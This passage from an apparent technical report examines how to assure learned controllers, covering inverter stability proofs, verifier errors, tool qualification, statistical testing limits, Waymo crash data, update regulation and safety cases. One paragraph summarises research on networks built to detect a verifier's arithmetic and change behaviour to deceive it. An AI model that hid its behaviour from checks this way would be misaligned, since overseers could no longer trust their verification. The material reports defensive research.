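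A hazard analysis of appliance damage therefore needs a second result, supported by the utility's load and solar data. Other hazards, such as feeding power into a line that people are repairing, do not depend on the slope, so tests of the trip functions have to cover them.

No tool can decide which property to prove. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the proofs and code but may not change a specification after reviewers approve it. Philipp notes that this protects the specification from tampering but does not make it correct, so a person still has to judge whether it expresses what they meant.

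### A feeder that changes after the proof

Suppose the utility reroutes a street's supply through a longer line during maintenance. X rises from 0.1 to 0.2, and LX rises from 0.73 to 1.47. The proof no longer applies, and the voltage oscillates as in the earlier example. On a 120-volt supply that would be at 127 volts without the inverter, the voltage jumps between about 127 and 120 volts.

The inverter has not changed, so it would still pass its type test, which is open-loop and does not involve X. The voltage never reaches the over-voltage trip's setting of 1.10, so the trip does not act. A smart meter that records only averages would show about 1.03, which looks normal.

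The default five-second response is usually too gradual to cause oscillation, so the risk comes from fast settings. If the utility chooses the fastest permitted response, one second, an inverter that updates once a second makes 90% of the correction at each update. Its voltage settles when X is 0.1 but oscillates when X is 0.2.

The best evidence would have been a proof for every value of X that the feeder can have. If the utility's switching plans had shown that X could reach 0.2, the condition for full correction would have required L below 5, and a reviewer would have rejected the default slope of 7.3. A laboratory test with a simulated line between the inverter and the voltage source would also have revealed the oscillation, but only if someone had tested X = 0.2.

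The inverter could also have detected the change itself. When it absorbs 29% of its rating, a model with X = 0.1 predicts a voltage drop of 0.029, but the inverter measures a drop of 0.059. A neighbour switching on a heavy load could explain one such reading, but not a long series of them. The runtime monitor of Henzinger and colleagues could miss the problem if its predictions still used the old X.

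In practice, the permitted range of X belongs in the operating domain, and someone at the utility has to check it before switching. This is harder for controllers that keep learning. One of the tasks Schoellig and colleagues list for future research is preserving guarantees while a controller learns in a changing system.

### Disturbances, delays and rounding

In service, load and sunshine keep changing while the voltage settles. If recordings show that these changes can shift the voltage by up to 0.004 at each step, twice as much as in the earlier example, it can move about 0.015 away from its resting point. A voltage that would otherwise rest at 1.043 could then reach 1.058. The recordings also need to cover unusual events, such as a large motor starting, and the manufacturer should count how often the disturbance exceeds the assumed size.

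A controller proved stable without delay can oscillate when there is delay. On the feeder with X = 0.2 and no delay, the voltage settles as long as the inverter makes less than 81% of the correction at each step, so the proof covers an inverter that makes 75%. If each correction uses a voltage measurement that is one step old, the limit falls to 1/(LX), or 68%, and the same inverter oscillates. The manufacturer therefore has to measure the delay from sensor to output in the finished product and include it in the proof.

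Rounding is a minor problem for a small volt-var network. If rounding changes the output by at most 0.01% of the inverter's rating, the voltage changes by less than 0.0001 when X is 0.1 and LX is 0.73. For larger networks, rounding can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted a verifier's results.

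Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that more precise arithmetic in the verifier does not guarantee that a proof holds for the installed network, because the installed network still rounds. In a common 32-bit number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Such sabotage is mainly a concern when a manufacturer buys a trained network from someone else. The paper mentions fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, as a possible remedy.

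Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's equations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general software verifiers on such code, after earlier attempts had mixed results.

### Qualifying the proof tool

Safety standards also cover the software that engineers use to develop and check a product. ISO 26262 grades each tool by two factors, as Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* explains. Tool impact is TI1 if an error in the tool could not introduce a fault into the product or hide one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if other steps would very probably prevent or catch the error, TD2 if this is moderately likely, and TD3 in all other cases. Together they give a tool confidence level, and only TCL2 and TCL3 require qualification. A manufacturer might grade a neural-network verifier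 like this:

| Use of the verifier | Impact | Detection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing early designs, with no role in the safety evidence | TI1 | Any | TCL1 |
| Proving a property, with a reliable independent check of the proof | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
| Proving a property that tests also check at some points | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Proving a property that nothing else checks | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

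A manufacturer can often add a check instead of qualifying the tool. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed 37 tools that a company used to develop automotive software. Eleven would initially have needed qualification. After the company added checks, many as simple as reading a log file, only one did.

IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes. According to a UL presentation on tool qualification (2024), the output of T1 tools, such as text editors, cannot end up in the product's code or data. T2 tools support testing or verification, and their errors can leave a defect undiscovered, so a neural-network verifier is T2. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that can contribute to the product. Training software arguably belongs in T3, since it produces the weights. Slotosch and colleagues say that IEC 61508 classifies each tool in isolation and that a developer cannot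 avoid qualifying a T3 tool by adding checks elsewhere.

A manufacturer can qualify a tool under ISO 26262 by relying on experience with it, evaluating its development process, testing it, or choosing one developed to a safety standard. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes a team that qualified its verifier with a set of tests. According to *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework* (2021), the tool's user is responsible for qualifying it, and the qualification applies only to a specific application. A supplier can help by providing a kit of documents and test reports.

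### Errors in neural-network verifiers

Testing a verifier requires problems with known answers. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks and planted 206 counterexamples in them. Strong automated searches found none of these counterexamples. A verifier that reported a proof for one of these cases had to be wrong.

Three of the four verifiers tested (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) reported proofs of false properties. Marabou did so for 90% to 100% of the false properties of two vision transformers, a type of image network. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT affected networks with a layer that averages neighbouring values. Both tools used the same software library, which wrongly treated the averaging window as always moving by its own width. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.

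No verifier reported a false proof for the plain, fully connected networks, the type closest to a volt-var network. A manufacturer should therefore qualify a verifier on the kinds of layers its product contains, and repeat the tests if a new version of the network adds another kind.

The annual competition for verifiers also records their errors. In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and gave one result that Ladner and colleagues counted as wrong or lacking a required counterexample. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and had 94 such results. Agate, an early version of a new tool, solved 254 and had 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 with no recorded errors. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code from their instructions. An assessor would find it hard to evaluate how such a tool was developed, so its qualification would have to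 depend on tests.

How many errors are counted depends partly on how the organisers treat rounding. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. When they also accepted counterexamples that fell short of violating the property by up to a millionth, the number of wrong results rose from 55 to 437 for one tool and from 2 to 20 for another. Under the 2026 rules, one tool can earn points for a counterexample that narrowly falls short while another earns points for proving the same property. An assessor needs a clearer answer, such as a proof that LX is below 0.9 instead of merely below 1.

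### Proofs that someone else can check

A second verifier is a weak check if it shares code with the first, as NeuralSAT did with α,β-CROWN. A stronger method is to have the verifier write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check each step. For the volt-var network, the running sums of the weights are that written proof, and a reviewer can check them with a spreadsheet.

For larger networks, the proof can be enormous because it has to rule out every case into which the tool split the problem. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps from such proofs in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but the verifier took 7% to 20% longer.

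The checker can be faulty too. Philipp found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, the general logic programs that many verification tools depend on. One solver produced valid proofs of a different problem from the one it was given. A similar mismatch can occur if an engineer exports outdated weights to the verifier, so the record should include a checksum of the weights that the manufacturer installs. Researchers have built a checker for Marabou's results and proved it correct, but verifying the verifiers remains underexplored, according to *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026).

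Both the people and the programs have to be independent. In CASS's (2023) template for assessing software under IEC 61508, the assessor records which document sections support compliance. To fit this process, a proof needs documents that the assessor can cite for the exact property, the assumptions, the tool version and the reviewer's findings.

Aviation already gives credit for formal proofs. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the aircraft software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. They must show that the method never reports a false property as true, and justify each assumption. They must also still run some tests on the actual hardware. This approach could suit a learned volt-var curve with a written slope limit, but not a camera network without a complete specification.

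IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, now has a comparable document. Part 3-2 (2024) contains requirements and guidance on mathematical and logical techniques, including a table of the properties they can assure.

### How central proofs should be

Some researchers want formal guarantees at the centre of safety certification. *Towards guaranteed safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a certificate others can check. The best argument for this is that a proof covers every case within its assumptions, including rare dangerous ones that tests can miss. A proof also puts those assumptions in writing. In the feeder example, an engineer who has the proof knows to recheck X before switching, which they would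 not learn from a long record of good tests.

Critics reply that specification and perception are the hardest parts of certification, and that a proof addresses neither. A car may brake perfectly for every obstacle in its model and still hit a pedestrian its vision network missed. Participants in the 2025 workshop that led to *Science of Safe AI* noted that formal verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form. They also criticised much robustness research for studying small, artificial changes to images instead of rain, fog or changes to the scene.

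Guarantees can be modest even for artificial changes to an image. Ladner and colleagues report a test in which a network classified 57% of small photographs correctly, but a verifier could guarantee the right answer for only 35% when each pixel's brightness could change by about 3%.

The common objection that neural networks are too large to verify exactly is weaker than it used to be, although *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification instead, considers exact verification intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. α,β-CROWN settled about 95% of 60,000 questions about six image networks within 1,000 seconds each, and the competition includes much larger networks. But each of these questions concerned only small changes to a single image. A competition benchmark that covers every state of a controlled system includes only tasks with two to six state variables.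 *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) makes a similar distinction for aircraft collision avoidance, where researchers have proved selected properties of a network but not that its whole policy agrees with the intended one.

One way to address the perception problem is to prove only what happens after perception. For example, a manufacturer can prove that a car stops in time if the measured distance is never more than 1 metre too long. The difficult question is then whether the 1-metre limit holds, and only tests can answer it, but the manufacturer knows from the proof what the tests have to show.

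The workshop's participants considered statistical guarantees more feasible for complex systems, but warned that they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about future inputs that may not hold. Statistical guarantees are also difficult to combine with conventional verification. Worst-case guarantees can make a system less safe if designers overestimate the worst case and make the system too cautious.

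The participants listed how to certify AI systems for different types of guarantee among the open research questions, and called for certification methods that keep pace with learning-based systems. They wanted developers to state their assumptions, because a system can fail when these do not hold. For systems that combine perception and control, such as a camera-guided autopilot, they also wanted to keep the judgement of pilots or operators who can override the system.

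How much a proof should count therefore depends on the product. For an inverter with one voltage input and a written curve, a proof can provide most of the evidence for stability, provided the utility keeps X within the proved range. In a car with a separate braking layer, it can cover the braking but not obstacle detection. An end-to-end driving network goes from camera images to brake commands without an intermediate distance measurement to which such a proof could apply.

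## Evidence from testing and operation, and what an update does to it

Where safety cannot be proved mathematically, as with a network that turns camera images directly into brake commands, a manufacturer has to show from tests and operating records that dangerous failures are rare enough. This evidence is stronger when the record is longer, its conditions are closer to those of later use, and the software has not changed.

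### How many hours support a failure rate

Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is

e^(−λT).

If the failure rate λ were 3/T, the probability of seeing no failures in T hours would be e⁻³, or about 5%, and it would be lower at any higher rate. An engineer who has seen no failures in T hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/T. To show at this confidence that a controller fails at most once in ten million hours, an engineer would need 30 million hours of operation without a failure, which would take a single unit about 3,400 years.

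The table uses the upper limits of the four SIL ranges as a scale, although they apply only to hardware failures:

| Failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one unit | With 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 3.4 years |

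Failures during the trial raise the bound. With one failure it is 4.7/T, and with three it is 7.8/T.

Functions that rarely have to act are much easier to test, because the evidence depends on how many times they act. The battery shutdown function in the earlier example is allowed to fail at most once in every 200 times it has to act. About 600 successful tests in a row would support this, which is a feasible number for a laboratory.

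The calculation assumes that the software never changes, that the trial has the same mix of conditions as later use, that failures are independent, and that someone notices every failure. A trial of 10,000 inverters can easily break these assumptions. If they are all in one region and no serious grid fault happens during the 125 days, the trial adds up to 30 million hours without testing how the controller responds to such a fault. When one happens, all 10,000 inverters may fail together.

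### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Two papers from 1993 made the classic argument that very high reliability takes too long to demonstrate by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for aircraft controls. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, over a million years with one copy running and 114 years with 10,000.

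Repairing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement still leaves testing impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

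Software that makes few decisions is an exception, because testers can run it much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a program with one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing to reach the same target, while one with ten inputs a second needs over a million years. The network of Gupta and colleagues, which might recalculate volt-var curves every two hours, is near the slow end, and a driving network is at the fast end.

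*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, but Part 7 acknowledges that demonstrating such high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Adding what engineers already know

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean record should change what an engineer already believes. If the engineer starts with no information and sees T hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

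T / (T + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is only an even chance of another 1,000.

Bayesian reasoning combines prior belief with new evidence. In Littlewood and Strigini's model, a and b describe the prior belief, and the expected failure rate after T failure-free hours is a/(b + T). With a = 1, b acts like a number of failure-free hours already seen. An engineer who expects a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour before the trial has b = 10 million, and a million failure-free hours lower the expected rate only to 0.91 × 10⁻⁷. One who expects 10⁻⁵ has b = 100,000 and ends at 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, still about nine times the 10⁻⁷ target. A million failure-free hours therefore support a rate of 10⁻⁷ only if there were already good reasons to expect it.

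Such reasons exist for a small volt-var network, because an engineer can check its whole response, but there is nothing comparable for a camera network. The developer's track record gives only limited assurance. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, someone with no other information would put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten projects.

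### The mileage calculation for automated cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to automated cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so about four million miles without one would be enough for the corresponding claim.

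The calculation is still disputed. On a system-safety mailing list, Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected to the assumption of 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Ladkin (2025), in a message of the same title, replied to another critic that the conclusion still holds and that a Bayesian version would give similar numbers. Strigini, whom Jones quotes, agreed that the car and its surroundings keep changing, but considered the calculation useful because it shows how little one can conclude from a record even in the best case.

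A large fleet can gather the evidence quickly enough, but a manufacturer that needs approval before the first sale does not yet have 100,000 cars on the road. Over 14 years, it would also replace the software many times.

### What driverless fleets have shown

One fleet has now reached the scale that RAND calculated. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. These are its figures for the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026:

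| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with about 50 at the benchmark rate. With three crashes, the upper bound on the crash rate is 7.8/T, or 0.035 per million miles, so chance cannot explain the difference. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

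Other studies support this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, which found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes for driverless Waymo cars than for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an earlier study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human drivers and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance.

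The benefit depends strongly on the type of crash. Waymo had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 340 the benchmark predicts, but 73 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 139. In many of the front-to-rear crashes, another driver probably hit the robotaxi. In Jang's study of the more severe rear-end crashes involving driverless cars from several operators, other vehicles struck the automated car about eight times as often as it struck them.

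Jang also found sources of bias in the federal crash data. Operators tow a driverless car that cannot resume driving, even if the damage is slight, so counting towed cars overstates the severity of its crashes. Injury rates are biased the other way, because about half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside to be injured. This accounts for roughly 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, have fallen about as much as injuries.

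The record is strong evidence for one company's cars, sensors, software and remote assistance, in the places where they drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars use only pre-mapped urban roads. The comparison excludes motorways, and none of the cities has significant snow. Even among these cities, the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 62% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. Miles driven under human supervision, which also figure in the Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance, are weaker evidence for driverless use because the human prevents some crashes the software would have caused.

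### Concentrating on rare cases in simulation

Most miles contain nothing dangerous, so developers can save effort by simulating only the dangerous moments. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles. If the car avoids a collision in all 30,000 varied simulations of this event, the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of one in 10,000 on its probability of failure. Multiplying this bound by the frequency of the event gives at most one such collision in a billion miles.

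If pedestrians step out ten times as often as assumed, the collision rate is ten times the estimate, and the calculation omits any danger that nobody thought to simulate. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* extends this method to estimate an accident rate from 118 weighted cases of 15 seconds each. Passing 118 randomly chosen cases would only show that the failure probability is below about 2.5% per case, so the estimate depends mainly on how the researchers chose and weighted the cases.

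Simulation can also show how a system would have handled real crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

A simulator is credible only if it matches reality in the conditions that matter. Engineers first check that it solves its equations correctly, for example by comparing it with an independent program. They then compare it with measurements they did not use to build it. For an inverter, they could replay a recorded day from a real feeder in the simulator and compare the voltages. For a car, they could predict the stopping distance in a track test before running it. These comparisons need to include conditions close to failure, since a simulator that is accurate at a voltage of 1.00 per unit may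 be wrong during a deep voltage dip. They also record the range of conditions in which the simulator proved accurate and discount results outside it.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The limiting factor then becomes doubt about the test equipment and the program that checks each result.

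### Voltage controllers that look alike until the limits tighten

Computing time need not limit how many hours a controller is tested in simulation. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent benchmark of simulated power-system tasks that run entirely on a graphics processor. It simulates one voltage-control task at about 414,000 half-hour steps per second. At that speed, it would simulate the 30 million hours in about two and a half minutes, compared with 3,400 years for a real inverter. But the simulator reuses a limited set of demand and solar data, so the extra hours would add little new information.

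In this task, a controller manages four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads on a 141-bus distribution network for one day. Pan and colleagues compared a standard reinforcement-learning controller with one whose training adjusted the penalties for breaking limits, with a conventional droop rule, and with no control at all. The table gives the average number of steps per day, out of 48, in which a voltage was outside its limits:

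| Controller | Ordinary conditions, 0.94 to 1.06 | Higher load, 0.94 to 1.06 | Narrowed band, 0.96 to 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, standard | 0 | 0.23 | 4.91 |
| Conventional droop rule | 0 | 0.33 | 5.97 |
| Learned, adjusted penalties | 0.007 | 0.83 | 7.94 |
| No control | 0 | 0.93 | 8.73 |

In ordinary conditions, even the network without any control stayed within its limits, so a perfect score there is not evidence that a controller is good. Narrowing the band changed the limits but not the controllers' actions, so the last column measures how much margin they had left. The standard learned controller reduced violations by 44% compared with no control, but the one trained specifically to respect limits reduced them by only 9%, less than the droop rule did.

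The test produced no high voltages, which is a serious gap for a street with many solar roofs. Even with solar capacity doubled, the voltage never rose above 1.00, so all the violations were low voltages. The ordinary test ran each of the five trained copies of a controller for only 30 days, and by the 3/T rule, 30 days without a violation is compatible with a violation on one day in ten. Pan and colleagues caution that good results on the benchmark do not guarantee safe operation on a real grid.

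### Evidence belongs to a version

An operating record is evidence about the version of the software that produced it. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. In their view, confidence in a repaired program seems to come only from running it for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

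Waymo pools the miles of all its software versions, because dividing them would weaken the statistics. It judges each new version by a separate safety process before release. Crash data accumulate too slowly to judge each version, as a rough calculation shows. The fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so a version in use for one month would cover about 17 million. If it had no serious-injury crashes, the upper bound on its crash rate would be 3/17, or 0.18 per million miles, just below the human benchmark of 0.23. A month is therefore barely enough to show that a version has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, and far too short to show anything about deaths.

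After an update to conventional software, engineers use change-impact analysis to limit the work. They list the changed parts, trace which other parts use their outputs, and identify the safety requirements and tests that the change could affect. This tracing is nearly useless inside a retrained network, but it still works for the code outside the network. In inverter firmware, for example, if the trip functions run in separate, unchanged code, the engineer can show which of their inputs the network influences and keep the rest of the evidence.

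When engineers repeat earlier tests on a retrained network (regression testing), the total score can rise even though the new network fails cases that the old one passed. Suppose the old network passed 9,900 of 10,000 recorded braking cases and the new one passes 9,930. The new network may have corrected 70 failures and introduced 40 new ones. If those 40 all involve cyclists at night, developers should not release the update. Developers also need test cases that they have not used before, since a network selected for its score on an old test set will do well on that set whether or not it has improved.

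A manufacturer can also run the new network in the background on cars in service, without letting it act, and compare its decisions with those of the old one. This catches many errors without risk. But the old network still controls the car, so engineers do not see the situations the new network's decisions would lead to.

### Controllers that keep learning

A controller that learns in service continuously creates new versions of itself. If 10,000 inverters each adjust their own networks every day, they produce 10,000 versions a day with 24 hours of evidence each, and pooling those hours no longer gives a valid bound for any single version.

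The simplest solution is to freeze the networks in service, collect their data, retrain centrally and release the result as a tested update. The controller then adapts more slowly, but everyone knows which version is running. Another approach is to let the controller adjust only a few numbers within fixed bounds, as Dong and Cui's inverter does with its gain. The evidence can then cover the whole permitted range and the rule that changes the gain. Testing several fixed gains is not enough, because a system that is stable at each of two settings can become unstable when it switches between them. The manufacturer should also limit how fast the gain can change, and give the inverter a tested setting to return to if the voltage starts to oscillate.

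### UN Regulation No. 156

For road vehicles, many countries apply UN Regulation No. 156, which came into force in January 2021. It covers updates installed in a workshop as well as over the air, and sets requirements for both the manufacturer and the vehicle.

The manufacturer needs a software update management system, a set of procedures that an approval authority or its technical service audits. The system's certificate is valid for at most three years. Before each update, the manufacturer must identify the target vehicles, confirm that the update is compatible with them, and assess whether it affects an approved system or any other system needed for safe driving. The manufacturer must also record whether the update adds or changes functions. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one before releasing the update.

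The vehicle must protect updates from tampering and have enough power to complete them. If an update fails, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must inform the user about the update and ensure that installation cannot endanger anyone, for example by preventing it while the vehicle is moving.

The regulation links software to approvals through an identification number called the RXSWIN, which an inspector can read from the vehicle. The number must change if an update leads to an extended or new approval, but other updates may leave it unchanged, so two cars with the same number may contain different network weights. The manufacturer's register records these differences, since it must list the software versions for each number, with data for checking that the files are unaltered. An inverter's certificate directly names the firmware version.

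Regulation No. 156 requires the manufacturer to assess every update but gives no test for deciding whether a retrained network is still safe. If a manufacturer argues that a retrained braking network performs the same function as before and so does not affect the approval, the authority should be sceptical unless the manufacturer has repeated the approval tests and compared the old and new networks case by case.

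### What a retrained network may inherit

Some of the old evidence remains useful after retraining, though usually with conditions:

| Evidence for the old network | Use for the retrained network |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Keep it if the function and operating domain are unchanged |
| Test cases | Keep the cases, but run them again |
| Proof of a property, such as a limit on the slope of a volt-var curve | Keep the method, but check the new weights |
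| Tests of a separate safety layer | Keep them if the layer and its inputs are unchanged, and check that the new network does not trigger it more often |
| Validation of the simulator | Keep it if the new network stays within the validated conditions |
| Failure-free hours in service | Use them only to form a prior belief |

The hardest part is converting the old network's hours of operation into a prior belief about the new one, because someone must judge how similar the two networks are. Littlewood and Strigini observed that no convincing measure of similarity existed for software in general. For neural networks, the size of the change in the weights is a poor substitute, since a small change can alter an important decision and a large one may have no effect on the network's decisions.

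Even slight doubt about an update can outweigh a long operating record. Suppose the old network ran for 30 million hours without failing, which supports an upper bound of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, and there is a 1% chance that retraining introduced a fault causing a failure every 1,000 hours. That chance adds 0.01 × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵, per hour to the expected failure rate, which is a hundred times the old bound.

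A limited release can remove much of that doubt. If 100 inverters run the new network for 50 hours each without a failure, the chance that it has such a fault falls from 1% to about one in 15,000, and the fault's contribution falls below 10⁻⁷. But those 5,000 hours would probably not expose a fault that causes a failure every 100,000 hours. If the chance of that fault is also 1%, it would add another 10⁻⁷, as much as the entire old bound. A manufacturer would need either hundreds of thousands of hours without a failure to show that the fault is unlikely, or an argument from the system's design that it could not cause harm.

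## Building the safety argument for a learned component

An argument from a system's design helps an assessor only if it is written down in a form that others can check, usually a safety case. A safety case contains claims about the system, the reasons and evidence for each claim, and a list of assumptions. The same case can combine evidence from proofs, laboratory tests, simulations and operating hours.

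### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts from one broad claim about a system in a stated use and environment, then divides it into narrower claims until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. Many industries draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that connects one level to the next. A diamond marks an unfinished branch.

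A small case for a single inverter with a learned volt-var curve might look like this, where L is the steepest slope of the curve and X is the feeder's reactance:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The inverter does not make the voltage oscillate on any feeder where the utility permits it |
| Argument | The voltage settles if LX is below 1, so it is enough to limit L and X |
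| Claim 1, with evidence | L is at most 5, according to a check of the weights and a checksum of the installed file |
| Claim 2, with evidence | X is at most 0.15, according to the utility's data for every switching arrangement |
| Assumption | The utility checks X again before it reroutes the supply |
| Justification | LX is at most 0.75, which leaves a margin for errors in the feeder data |

A reviewer can challenge a specific part of this case, for example by asking whether the utility's data include the arrangement it uses during maintenance. If they do not, claim 2 fails and the main claim is unsupported, even though the proof is correct.

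### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, first published in April 2020, is an American standard for the safety cases of vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The third edition added examples for self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

The 281-page safety standard for autonomous vehicles from Underwriters Laboratories (UL) concentrates on the quality of the safety argument rather than on required technology and tests, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL says the standard sets no pass or fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. It prescribes topics that every safety case must address, such as risk analysis, the design process and testing. It also contains lists of prompts, to which developers should add whatever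 else matters for their own vehicle.

The standard's scope can extend beyond the vehicle to infrastructure, maintenance and support services if safety depends on them, but it does not cover how well a human driver supervises the car or takes over from it. A manufacturer of driver-assistance systems therefore needs other evidence on whether drivers stay attentive. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

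Developers still use UL 4600. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines it with ISO 5083, a newer document on automated driving.

### The six stages of AMLAS

UL 4600 applies to the whole product. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process for a learned component inside it. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their own evidence, and the completed patterns form the component's safety case. The method could help a manufacturer write the assurance argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires.

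*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar estimates that a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network uses the camera image to decide whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then rejects images that differ too much from the training data, to prevent braking for other objects. If the detection also passes a check against simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, SMIRK brakes at full power.

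**Scoping.** Safety engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet, given the backup components and people who could intervene. SMIRK's operating domain is a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking fully when it isn't necessary. The driver can still brake in the first case but has no chance to counteract the second.

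**Requirements.** The engineers translate these needs into measurable performance and state the variations under which it must hold. Hawkins and colleagues warn that some errors affect safety more than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30, although each counts as one error. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers test them in simulation.

The developers specify what would make the component's data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. They prepare one dataset for development and another for their own tests. Other people collect a third dataset for verification, which the developers don't see, and look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The SMIRK team simulated 4,928 scenarios using eight human figures and 100 using objects such as cones. They trained the network on three of the figures and kept three others for verification, including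 the only child and the only construction worker.

**Learning.** The developers train the network, record their main decisions and test candidate networks on the second dataset. SMIRK's developers chose a confidence threshold that kept false detections to 0.1% of images in the development data. The rate was 0.42% in their own test data, so they needed the anomaly detector to meet the requirement.

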